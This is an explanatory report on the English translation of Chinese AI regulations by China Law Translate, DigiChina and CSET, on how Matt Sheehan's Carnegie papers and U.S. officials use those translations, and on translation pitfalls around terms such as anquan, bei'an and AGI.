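# China Law Translate and Western analysis of Chinese AI governance

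## The three projects that translate Chinese AI rules into English

China Law Translate (CLT) is a free website that publishes English translations of Chinese laws and regulations, with commentary. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, started it in 2013. DigiChina, now at Stanford University, and the translation team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also translate Chinese documents on artificial intelligence for much the same readers. Researchers and officials who follow Chinese AI policy but don't read Chinese rely heavily on these projects, and some who do read it, such as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, use all three.

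The projects exist because information about AI passes more easily from English into Chinese than from Chinese into English. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, described this "language asymmetry" in 2019. Chinese outlets translate and analyse big English-language developments, such as a DeepMind result or a report on malicious uses of AI, within a day or two, which Ding credited to a large and fiercely competitive Chinese science and technology press. English-speaking readers have nothing on that scale. Ding thought this led Western observers to keep overrating Chinese AI companies, partly because few of them looked at what the companies were doing technically. A Chinese-language essay by the investor Li Guofei did look at this, drawing on interviews with Tencent insiders. It reported that the company's departments hoarded customer data, which left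 its algorithms with imprecise profiles of users.

### Which documents bind

China has no single AI law. DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026) lists rules found in laws, regulations and mandatory national standards. There is also a much larger body of plans, drafts and proposals. All these documents can look alike in English translation, but their legal force differs greatly.

| Document | Issuer | Does it bind? | Example in AI |
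|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental rules | Ministries and agencies | Yes, but they rank below laws | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies | Only if mandatory, or if a binding rule adopts it | Standard for labelling AI-generated content (2025, mandatory) |
| Party or government policy document | Communist Party leadership, State Council | It steers officials and puts no direct legal duty on companies | New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) |
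| Draft for comment | The agency that is writing the rule | No | Draft rules on human-like AI services (December 2025) |
| Scholars' draft | Academics | No, and it has no official standing | Model AI law (2024) |

Most of the detailed duties come from departmental rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide for companies from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, places these rules and some lower-ranking official documents under three basic statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The recommendation-algorithm rules of March 2022 are typical. They require providers to give users a switch that turns off personalised recommendations. Providers whose algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilise people must also file information with the regulator (*bei'an*, 备案) and carry out a security assessment.

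The legislature has so far added little detail of its own. A 2025 amendment put AI into the Cybersecurity Law for the first time, in an article that directs the state to support innovation and strengthen supervision but sets no detailed compliance duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. A general AI law appears in the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has come out.

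A draft for comment can become binding within months. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator and main author of the AI rules, released draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 (Xinhua, *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services*, 2025). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that the consultation closed on 25 January 2026 and that the CAC and four other authorities adopted the measures on 10 April. The measures took effect on 15 July (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). The text can change considerably before adoption. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023) describes the final generative AI rules as "substantially revised" from the draft, so an English version of the draft soon became a poor guide to the law.

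### China Law Translate

Daum's motive was practical. A revised Criminal Procedure Law of 290 articles had recently appeared, and the Supreme People's Court, the prosecution service and the police ministry had added documents of 548, 708 and 376 articles. In *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?* (China Law & Policy, 2015), Daum explained that foreign specialists kept translating the same passages separately and rarely shared the results.

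The site's software split each text into sentences. Readers could open a translation panel without logging in, compare the Chinese with the English and rewrite any sentence, and later visitors saw the new wording. The software recorded every change, so Daum could undo vandalism. Sentences that no one had translated stayed in Chinese. An early notice to users, which survives in The Living Library's *China Law Translate (CLT), a collaborative translation project*, warned that some texts might be incomplete or less than fluent.

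By 2015, only about 1% of visitors had ever opened the translation panel. When the interviewer asked how he guaranteed accuracy, Daum said that he didn't, but that CLT did its best and any reader could correct a mistake. Since so few visitors opened the panel, that check must have depended on Daum and a few regulars. About 20% of the traffic at the time came from people in China reading the Chinese text, which Daum guessed was because CLT's pages were easier to search than the official ones.

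Daum said in The China Project's *How China’s laws and social credit system actually work* (2022) that the site was still "Wiki style", but that he had not appreciated how few people can translate Chinese law. He said contributors would join for a while and work on some documents, but few translated consistently. In March 2025, The Wire China described Daum as a contributing editor and the site as a host of open-source translations and analysis. This suggests a small editorial operation that still accepts outside help but relies on it less than it did in 2013. Daum mentioned no outside funder in the 2015 interview. Frequent users earned points, badges and sometimes a T-shirt.

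CLT's AI translations include two of the central departmental rules, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* and the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for deepfakes and other generated media. CSET's document database, AGORA, reprints both translations with credit and with a warning that the copies may leave out the translators' notes.

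### DigiChina and CSET

DigiChina began as an informal arrangement among specialists at think tanks, consultancies and universities. Its editor, Graham Webster, recalled in Stanford FSI's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* that colleagues got him involved while he was working at the same Yale centre as Daum. People in Washington often told Webster that China's technology policy was all secret, and he answered that a great deal of it is public for anyone who reads Chinese.

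DigiChina published its first work in July 2017 under the think tank New America, which credits it with the first complete English version of that year's New Generation AI Development Plan, a programme for Chinese AI up to 2030. In 2018 a fund run by the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center gave the project $250,000. Tim Hwang wrote in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* that the fund did so because international discussion of Chinese AI policy often took place "in a vacuum", without the documents themselves. Volunteers were doing the translating at the time. By about 2020 DigiChina had moved to Stanford, and more than 40 people had contributed to its publications. It had also won a two-year grant from the Ford Foundation, which it still names as its major funder.

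Translation "has been a little less important" to DigiChina in recent years, Webster told Justin Hendrix (2025) in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*. DigiChina now publishes long reports, such as a December 2025 study of Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), and has published a lexicon entry on how Chinese writers discuss "agentic AI". It also runs forums. In May 2025 it asked eight specialists what was new, old or missing in a message on AI from Xi Jinping to the Politburo. Webster did not explain the shift. The reason may be that CLT already covers the rules, or that software now gives analysts a usable first draft.

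CSET works more like a conventional translation office. Ben Murphy, who manages the team, spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency in roles including linguist, analyst and translation manager, according to CSET's *Ben Murphy*. The centre opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

CSET's handling of the scholars' draft shows how it usually works. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) released their model law, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, through a university institute's WeChat account on 16 March 2024. An outside company, Etcetera Language Group, translated it, Murphy edited the translation, and CSET dated the English version 2 May. The first page links to the Chinese original and to an archived copy. Archiving is useful because Chinese policy documents have become harder to access, as Naughton and Yang (2025) point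 out in *Introducing the China Policy Document Navigator*.

CSET's footnotes explain translation choices that readers of the English could not otherwise see. In one, CSET cautions that the phrase translated as "outside the PRC" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries. The team has also released a glossary of more than 15,000 Chinese technical terms, which Dewey Murdick announced. Anyone can request a translation through a public form.

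### Choice of texts, speed and commentary

The three projects overlap less than their shared subject suggests. Daum steered CLT towards public law because paid services already catered to business. One such service, East View, sells access to a database of over 24,000 English translations of Chinese legislation. CLT's busiest pages in 2015 included drafts on domestic violence and counter-terrorism that Daum thought nobody else would bother with. DigiChina covered plans and political speeches as well as laws. CSET often translates documents further removed from legislation. Of the seven AI white papers that CSET (2023) selected, six came from two think tanks under China's industry ministry, and one of those six was written jointly with a research arm of the retailer JD. None of the seven is legally binding, but they are good evidence of what well-placed Chinese experts think and of what standards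 may come.

A reader's picture of China depends on which archive they use. CLT's pages are full of duties and prohibitions, while CSET's white papers are largely about industrial competition and technical standards. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* makes a related argument about a fourth archive, Interpret: China, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington hosts. After comparing 335 Chinese texts with their English versions, the study concludes that the archive shapes its readers' idea of China more through the choice of what to translate than through systematic differences in wording. The study did not examine what readers took from the texts, but its point about selection applies readily to the other three archives.

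Speed varies even more. CLT's page for the Interim Measures is dated 13 July 2023, the day the CAC released the Chinese text. CLT can revise its pages, so the date doesn't prove that the whole translation was up that day, but the Australian National University's library copied CLT's version on 28 July. The subscription journal China Law & Practice dates its own translation, *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Mok 2023), to 4 August, eleven days before the rules took effect. CSET's seven white papers took far longer. The quickest appeared in English 47 days after the Chinese, three others took between 55 and 71 days, and the other three took more than six months. White papers are long and their readers can usually wait, whereas companies had only 33 days to prepare for the Interim Measures.

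Each project's commentary reflects its purpose. Daum writes as a lawyer explaining law. One of his early, popular essays was about "picking quarrels", a vague offence that the police have used against activists, and he later became known for disputing Western accounts of China's social credit system. DigiChina wants policy debates to rest on primary sources, and Webster hoped it would get people past caricatures such as the "AI arms race", so it collects opinions from specialists who may disagree. CSET studies technology from a national security standpoint. Its translators mostly just add notes on wording, and its analysts make their arguments in separate reports, which often draw on the Chinese sources.

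### What machine translation has changed

Anyone can now use software to translate a Chinese regulation into English in seconds, and these translations circulate alongside more careful ones. The law firm Sidley Austin's website has a copy of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) in which the heading "Order No. 15" appears as "make No. 15". The Chinese character 令 can mean an order or, as a verb, to make someone do something, and the software evidently chose the verb. Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* has the same error and is labeled "unofficial translation", the same label that AGORA gives to CLT's work.

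A worse case is *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026), a blogger's April post of a Google translation of China's new rules on ethics reviews for AI research. In it, the rules promise technology to prevent "human-to-human transmission" and require some projects to undergo "Home review", which should be "expert review". The Chinese word for expert, 专家, ends in a character that means home on its own, and the posted text breaks at that character. A few articles later, "moon" appears where the word for month was split across two lines. Hard line breaks in the source document probably caused both errors, and removing them would probably have fixed the errors without any knowledge of law. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has a readable version of the same measures.

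Daum, who argues for human translators, wants them to understand the law as well as write clean sentences. In 2015 he called law "a kind of second language" and said that a translator has to understand both the Chinese and the foreign legal system to find the right term. Research on machine translation tests this only in part. Lijie Ding, in *A Comparative Study on the Quality of English-Chinese Translation of Legal Texts*, judged both ChatGPT and four online translation engines satisfactory from Chinese into English. An, Jungo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Before Translation*, ran six models on about 18,100 sentence pairs from Swiss statutes. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers, came first on all four measures. But Mistral-Small, which costs $0.15 per million output tokens, narrowly beat another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which costs $5.40,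 on all four.

Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what a reader can get today. The choice of Switzerland is a bigger problem, because its German, French and Italian statutes are official versions of the same law, and a term in one nearly always has an agreed counterpart in the others. Nobody has fixed such counterparts between Chinese and American law. *Bei'an* can be translated as "filing", "registration" or "record-filing", and an American lawyer may take "filing" for a formality and "registration" for something close to permission. To choose well, a translator has to know what the Chinese regulator does with the submission and what the English word will suggest.

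Some of this knowledge is in the document itself. The Chinese term in the scholars' draft can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general AI". CSET's translator chose "general AI" because Article 94 defines the term as AI with broad cognitive capabilities rather than AI that resembles human thought. A current model given the whole draft could plausibly reach the same translation from that definition, and could write the footnote too if the user asked for one. This weakens Daum's argument about who must produce the first draft, but the argument still holds for whoever has to check it.

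Translation errors are harder to notice when the English is fluent. ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* gives an example from a professional translator, in this case from English into Chinese. An academic abstract reported "limited evidence" that bilingual children are slower to learn to speak, meaning the evidence was too weak to support that conclusion. Google Translate and ChatGPT both produced a fluent Chinese sentence saying that there was evidence, with some limits. The blogger who posted the ethics rules could see that the text was clumsy and asked readers for a better one, but a reader of the bilingualism sentence would have had no reason to ask.

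## How researchers and officials use the translations

When a research paper links to a China Law Translate page, the footnote doesn't show how the author used the translation. The author may have included the link only so that readers who don't know Chinese can check the text. The author may also have needed the English to write the passage, or reached a different conclusion because of the translation.

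The link alone is enough to establish access. Signs of dependence are that the author doesn't read Chinese, repeats the translator's wording or mistakes, and cites no Chinese source. It is hardest to establish that a translation changed an author's conclusion, because this requires an earlier draft, a statement from the author, or an argument that depends on the translator's choice of words. CSET's footnote on the phrase "outside the PRC" in the scholars' draft could change a conclusion, since a lawyer who had assumed that the draft treated Hong Kong companies as domestic would have to reconsider after reading it.

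Matt Sheehan's papers for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, are good evidence of how researchers use the translations. They link to all three translation projects, and Sheehan often explains where a piece of information came from.

### The English versions in Sheehan's 2023 paper

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) sets out to explain what China's AI rules contain and who shapes them. Its table of significant policy documents links to the Chinese originals and to English translations where Sheehan had them. The text gives the number of documents as ten, but the table lists nine.

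| Document | Date | English version linked |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | DigiChina |
| Governance principles for "responsible" AI | June 2019 | DigiChina |
| Party outline for a "rule-of-law-based society" | December 2020 | CLT (partial) |
| Guiding opinions on governing algorithms | September 2021 | DigiChina |
| Ethical norms for AI | September 2021 | CSET |
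| Recommendation-algorithm rules | December 2021 | CLT |
| Opinions on ethics in science and technology | March 2022 | None |
| Deep synthesis rules | November 2022 | CLT |
| Generative AI rules, draft for comment | April 2023 | DigiChina |

DigiChina has the most entries, but CLT supplies the two binding regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. Sheehan analyses these two and the draft on generative AI most closely. For the draft, Sheehan used DigiChina's English text and also linked to an overview on CLT.

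The English links seem to be mainly for readers, since all nine entries also link to the Chinese original. Sheehan summarised even the document that had no translation, noting that it grew out of a 2021 draft from the science ministry and singles out AI, the life sciences and medicine as areas of particular concern. Without a translation, though, readers who don't know Chinese couldn't check the summary.

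Sheehan's paper depends somewhat on the translators' wording. In a note under the table, Sheehan explains that translators render the stock phrases in Chinese titles slightly differently, and that the paper tries to follow one translation source for each document. As a result, one set of rules is on "management" and another on "administration". The choice of translation affects what English readers call the rules but hardly affects Sheehan's argument about them.

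### What the translated text can and cannot explain

Sheehan calls the method "reverse engineering". It starts with a finished regulation, breaks it into terms, concepts and requirements, and traces each one back to its origin through what Sheehan calls a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is real-world conditions, such as a new technology or business model that creates a problem. The second is the ideology of the Communist Party and the priorities of Xi Jinping, which determine how officials understand the problem. The third is a "world of ideas", in which academics, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over solutions. The fourth is the party and state bureaucracy that writes the rule. Sheehan warns that proposals often move back and forth between layers.

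The 2023 paper introduces this model, and *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) applies it in full to the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. Readers can follow its sources step by step and see how they change as the argument moves away from the final text.

Article 20 of the recommendation-algorithm rules, for example, requires platforms that use algorithms to assign work to protect workers' rights to pay and rest. A reader of the English can see that this is odd in a regulation mostly about online content, but can't tell from the translation why the requirement is there.

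Sheehan traced it to a controversy over food delivery. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long exposé that drew on Chinese sociologists' years of surveys of delivery workers. The article, which went viral, described how the algorithms of the delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me set delivery times so short that drivers ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet them. In July 2021 seven agencies told platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times, and in August the CAC published its draft on recommendation algorithms.

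These dates make a connection plausible, but advisers who had worked on the regulation gave better evidence. They told Sheehan that the article and the public anger it caused were the reason for the provisions on workers. A translation of the regulation could not have shown this. Sheehan also linked to an English version of the *Renwu* article from the website Chuang, so translators of laws were not the only translators who mattered here.

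The source of a term can be just as hard to find in English. To learn when officials began to worry about recommendation algorithms, Sheehan searched Chinese state media for 算法推荐, "algorithmic recommendation". Between 2014 and 2016, it or a close variant appeared in an article every couple of months, usually in passing. In December 2016 the founder of ByteDance, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the company's news app Toutiao didn't need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily* published a rebuttal within days, without naming the app. In September 2017 its website published three articles on consecutive days attacking recommendation algorithms. This kind of search requires the Chinese characters and a large archive of Chinese newspapers. Searching the translation projects for the English phrase would mostly turn up the regulation and commentary on it.

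The term "deep synthesis" has a similar history. Sheehan found no use of it in state media before May 2020, when Tencent's in-house research institute proposed it as a neutral replacement for "deepfake". It then appeared in the title of the CAC's January 2022 draft. Someone who read only the final rules in English could not tell that a company had promoted the term, since the rules mention neither Tencent nor the word "deepfake". Even with Chinese sources, Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent lobbied for the term or regulators simply picked it up, and called this a "mystery".

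Some steps of the analysis can be done in English. The CAC alone issued the draft rule on recommendation algorithms, but the final version added the market regulator as a signatory and a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition. Sheehan inferred that the market regulator, which enforces antitrust law, had probably asked for the ban. A reader can infer the same by comparing the draft and final texts on CLT. Sheehan also inferred which CAC bureau had written a rule by looking at which one was collecting comments on the draft. A translation of only the rule's articles would omit that detail.

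Having both the draft and final rules in English also lets readers check Sheehan's claims. Sheehan's 2024 paper first treats Article 20 as one of the additions made after the draft. A few pages later, it says the August 2021 draft already contained provisions to protect workers. These statements conflict unless the first is meant more loosely than it appears. A reader who doesn't know Chinese can check by comparing CLT's two translations, which is probably the best argument for linking to them.

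Readers need to look furthest beyond the text to understand the algorithm registry, the CAC's database of algorithms that companies have filed. The rules require only basic information, such as an algorithm's name, type and use, along with a self-assessment report. Sheehan found a user manual on the registry's website with screenshots of the filing process. The screenshots showed that companies also had to list the datasets used to train the algorithm and state whether the input data included biometric features. Someone who read only the English translation of the rules would underestimate how much information the CAC was collecting.

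### The links in the 2024 and 2025 papers

The 2024 paper links to ten CLT pages, four DigiChina pages and one CSET page. Nearly all the CLT pages are legal texts, including the draft and final versions of both sets of rules, a draft section of the civil code and two CAC regulations from 2019. Two of the DigiChina pages are translations, and the other two are background pieces on the CAC and on a government think tank. The CSET page is a study of an industry alliance that the CAC had asked to look into deepfakes and recommendation algorithms.

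The 2024 paper has many more CLT links than the 2023 table because it follows two regulations through several years of drafts and predecessors, which gave Sheehan more legal texts to link to. The increase doesn't show that Sheehan had become more dependent on the site. For the final recommendation-algorithm rules, Sheehan linked to CLT in one place and to DigiChina in another, so the paper presumably didn't depend much on the wording of either translation.

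In the acknowledgments, Sheehan thanks CLT's founder, Jeremy Daum, along with Zhang Peng and Jamie Horsley, for "helpful feedback and corrections" on an early draft. Sheehan doesn't specify who corrected what, so Daum's part may have been small. But corrections change a paper, so this is better evidence that Daum affected Sheehan's work than any of the ten links, and a citation count would not include it.

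A later paper by Sheehan and Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) covers the shifts in Chinese AI policy from 2017 to the months after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. Six of its 92 endnotes cite CLT, for five texts: the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and the labelling of AI-generated content, and the draft and final rules on generative AI. Three notes cite DigiChina, two for translations and one for its forum on Xi's Politburo message. Another three cite CSET, one for a translation and two for studies of AI research.

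| Paper | CLT pages | DigiChina pages | CSET pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 2025 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Both papers use CLT almost entirely as a source of legal texts, while they also use DigiChina and CSET for analysis. This matches the division of labour among the projects. A link to DigiChina or CSET is therefore more likely to include someone's interpretation, which is more likely to change a conclusion than a legal text alone.

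The 2025 notes also cite about ten Chinese-language sources directly. One is a CAC announcement, which Singer and Sheehan used to show that 238 generative AI services had filed with the agency in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. For the labelling rules, they cited the official Chinese notice and CLT's translation in consecutive notes. They clearly had the original, so they included the CLT note for readers.

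Their discussion of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI looks more like dependence on translations. They cited two English sources, Bill Bishop's newsletter *Sinocism* and DigiChina's forum, and took from *Sinocism* the wording of a passage on the laws and ethical guidelines that China planned to speed up. But they printed Xi's phrase about unprecedented risks in both Chinese and English, so they may have used the English sources for convenience rather than out of need.

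Another note shows the risk of reading too much into any single citation. Singer and Sheehan make a point about the final generative AI rules but cite CLT's translation of the draft, most likely by mistake, since they had cited the final text four notes earlier. A reader who followed the link would reach a superseded document. Singer and Sheehan also acknowledge using AI tools for "preliminary desk research". A researcher could use such a tool to read a Chinese document and leave no record of it in the notes, or cite CLT instead because readers need a stable link. Either practice would make citations a less reliable guide to what researchers actually read.

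### Readers who meet the translations at second hand

Many people learn about Chinese AI rules from Sheehan without opening a translation. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offers an audio version of Sheehan's 2023 paper. BlueDot says its course covers China in a more structured way than other governments because learners will probably know less about how policy is made there. These learners are the least able to check Sheehan's account against a Chinese text, and the recording has no table of links for them to click on.

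*AI and the Law*, a free online casebook on H2O, includes Sheehan's paper *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. The casebook's editor introduces China and the EU as the "two poles" of AI regulation. The Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development has published an adapted version of the paper as an essay.

All this extends the reach of the documents that CLT, DigiChina and CSET translated, but the translators can't be credited with the whole audience. A BlueDot student depends heavily on Sheehan, who depended much less on CLT because he reads Chinese and interviewed people involved in the drafting. If CLT had never translated the deep synthesis rules, the student would very likely have heard much the same account, perhaps with slightly different names for the regulations.

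Sheehan gives translation some credit for the state of the field. He writes in the 2023 paper that mainstream international discussion largely ignored Chinese technology policy ten years earlier, whereas analysts now often publish translations and commentary within days of a document's release. Sheehan presents the series as building on that work by looking for signs of a policy before the document exists. Because the texts were already in English, Sheehan could spend the papers on where the rules came from instead of on what they said, a benefit that individual footnotes don't record.

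### Officials

Official use of the translations is much less well documented. According to China Law & Policy's 2015 interview with Daum, the US Congress had already cited CLT. China did not issue its first detailed rules on algorithms until six years later, so the citation must have concerned some other area of law. It shows that CLT was known in Washington by 2015, but not how Congress learns about Chinese AI policy.

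The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on the security implications of trade with China, is a more recent point of contact between officials and the translation projects. The commission held a hearing on China's data strategy on 30 April 2026. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cory, 2026) includes a section on how China's system for governing data developed. Nigel Cory is a director at the consultancy Crowell Global Advisors and a fellow at the National Bureau of Asian Research.

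A witness before the commission could cite either a translation of a Chinese rule or a specialist's analysis of it. With a translation, a commissioner can look up the relevant article of the rule and see whether it supports the witness. If the witness cites an analysis instead, the commissioner gets the witness's reading of a specialist's reading of a Chinese document. The specialist may well have understood the document better than the witness or the commissioner would have, which is a good reason to cite the analysis. But if a qualification is lost along the way, the commissioner would have to go back two steps to find it.

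Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, was on the hearing's opening panel with Cory, according to the agenda in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026). Commissioners could question him in person. CSET may influence officials as much through appearances like this as through its translations, just as Daum's clearest effect on Sheehan's work came through comments on a draft.

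*The People's Republic of Data*, an issue brief the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published in August 2026, begins with the finding that China designated data a "factor of production" in 2020, putting it in the same category as land, labour and capital. A staff member could have taken that from the Chinese policy document, an English translation or any of the many analyses that repeat it. The claim is now so familiar to people who follow Chinese data policy that even a footnote to a translation would be weak evidence that the commission learned it there.

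## Mistakes about a term or a document's legal status

Readers of an English translation can misunderstand a term because the English word suggests something that the Chinese word doesn't. They can also understand every word but mistake the document's legal status, usually by treating a draft or an academic proposal as law. Readers can usually correct both kinds of mistake by checking the Chinese text and the document's history, but they need other evidence to settle arguments about how officials apply a rule.

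### Anquan: safety or security

*Anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so a translator into English has to pick one. In Western writing on AI, "safety" suggests accidents, dangerous capabilities and loss of control, while "security" suggests hackers, spies and threats to the state.

A translator's word choice can look like a change of policy. China's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI encouraged the use of *anquan* software and required providers to offer an *anquan* service. DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), uses "secure" in both places. CLT's translation of the final Interim Measures, which AGORA reprints, uses "safe" in the matching articles. A reader comparing the two could conclude that regulators had moved from security towards safety in three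 months, when only the translator had changed. CLT also varies its wording within the document, using "security" in Articles 3 and 17.

The choice matters most in Article 17, which requires some providers to carry out an *anquan* assessment. Longterm Wiki's *Generative AI Interim Measures*, a reference page on CLT's translation, calls these "safety assessments" in its summary and "security assessments" a few lines later. To people who work on AI safety, a safety assessment before launch means testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could deceive its developers. But Article 17 applies only to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", so the requirement depends on a service's potential political influence, however capable the model is.

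Translating 安全 as "security" everywhere would cause the opposite problem. In October 2026 Xinhua reported the commerce ministry's reasons for proposing export controls on AI that generates malicious code. The ministry's spokesperson warned that in the wrong hands such AI could harm both 国家安全, national security, and 人类共同安全, the common safety of humanity, and added that AI must stay under human control. An accurate translation needs both words, because "security" alone would make the passage sound like a statement about rivalry between states, and "safety" alone would hide the national security motive.

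### Bei'an: filing, registration or licence

Translators usually translate *bei'an* (备案) as "filing" or "registration". Both are defensible, but "licence" is wrong because Chinese law has a separate term for a permit. The Interim Measures use both Chinese terms. Under Article 17, providers of influential services must file their algorithms. Under Article 23, a provider must obtain an administrative permit when another law or regulation requires one.

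The distinction between licensing and registration was central to Model Law 2.0, an academic proposal that several Chinese institutes and universities published in April 2024. According to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), the proposal would require licences only for activities on a "negative list" and registration for the rest, to avoid overburdening companies. If a translator called both requirements "licensing", an English reader would think the scholars wanted the state to license all AI.

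News reports often blur filing and approval. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, cite a report from September 2023 that eleven companies had completed algorithm filings and "received approval" to offer their services. They took this to suggest that the companies had also passed security assessments, but could not tell whether all eleven had been obliged to file. "Approval" suggests that a chatbot needs a permit before launch, which is more than Article 17 requires, while "filing" alone leaves out the security assessment that the article also requires.

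The Hong Kong law firm Haldanes describes a "dual-track" system, with one filing for certain algorithms and another for generative AI models. An English report that a company "has filed" may therefore cover only one of the two filings the company has to make. A better translation of the term also wouldn't show whether the regulator uses filing to decide who may launch, because that depends on how the regulator acts.

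### 通用人工智能: artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn any intellectual task that a human can. It can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that handles many different tasks, as today's chatbots do. If a city promised to support 通用人工智能, translating the term as "AGI" would make the city sound as if it were racing to match the human mind, while "general-purpose AI" would make the promise sound like ordinary support for the software industry.

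William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at CSET, consider it a myth that Chinese writers mean something different by the term translated as "AGI", and that the translation therefore credits them with a Western goal. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the Chinese and English terms have the same origin. Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. Their stronger argument is that their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

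The term's origin shows what Wang meant by it, but not what an official means by it twenty years later. The bracketed "AGI" is better evidence, though only for documents that include it. CSET's own translation of the scholars' draft AI law uses "general AI" instead, because of how the draft defines the term. "AGI" is probably a sensible first guess that a translator should drop when the document defines the term differently.

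Hannas and Chang also conclude that both sides are talking about "the same endgame", which is a much larger claim than saying they use the same word. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), Ding described a review of about 20 large language models, about half of which came with a section on ethics, governance or safety. These sections were mostly about bias, fairness and toxic content, not AGI. Ding had also translated Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, who argued that researchers should not touch "strong AI" at all. So some Chinese scientists were discussing AGI in the Western sense in 2023, but Ding thought the discussion was less developed than in the West.

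### The 2023 generative AI rules, before and after comment

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. According to Sun and Zeng, it approved the final version internally on 23 May but did not publish it until July. So for about seven weeks, outsiders were analysing a text that the agency had already replaced.

CLT's page for the final rules links to a chart comparing them with the draft and to a post on the key changes. The main differences between DigiChina's English draft and CLT's English final text are:

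| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers take "effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Providers take "effective measures" to increase these qualities (Art. 7) |
| AI not offered to the public | Unclear (Art. 2) | Exempt (Art. 2) |
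| Security assessment and filing | Every service for the public (Art. 6) | Services that can sway opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Prohibited output | Prevent a repeat within three months (Art. 15) | Stop it, remove it, make corrections and report it (Art. 14) |
| Users' real identities | Required (Art. 9) | No such article |
| Profiling users from their input | Banned (Art. 11) | No such ban |
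| The rules' own fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) |

The "true and accurate" requirement worried several specialists in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum on the draft. Kimball Chen warned that it could be a considerable burden if it was not revised, because language models learn patterns and have no built-in way to tell what is true. Sheehan noted that it made sense for chatbots but not for AI-generated images. The final rules require providers to make an effort toward accuracy rather than guarantee it, and the effort can depend on the type of service. A provider whose service gives a false answer can therefore point to the measures it took, while the draft could have treated that single answer as a violation.

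Helen Toner of CSET made the boldest prediction about training data, which was that the draft's demands would most likely leave Chinese developers struggling to assemble the enormous datasets they needed to keep up with foreign competitors. The final rules softened the demand on data quality as they had the demand on output, which removed much of the basis for this prediction. But they kept the ban on infringing intellectual property and the requirement for consent or another legal basis for using personal information.

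In June 2023, when only the draft was public, Ding pointed out that Chinese drafts are often "significantly revised or softened", as had happened with the data-storage rules in the Cybersecurity Law. Based on that pattern, Ding predicted that the training-data rules would ease but that companies would still have to control political content. Both predictions were right. The final Article 4 still requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", and Article 17 still singles out services that can influence public opinion.

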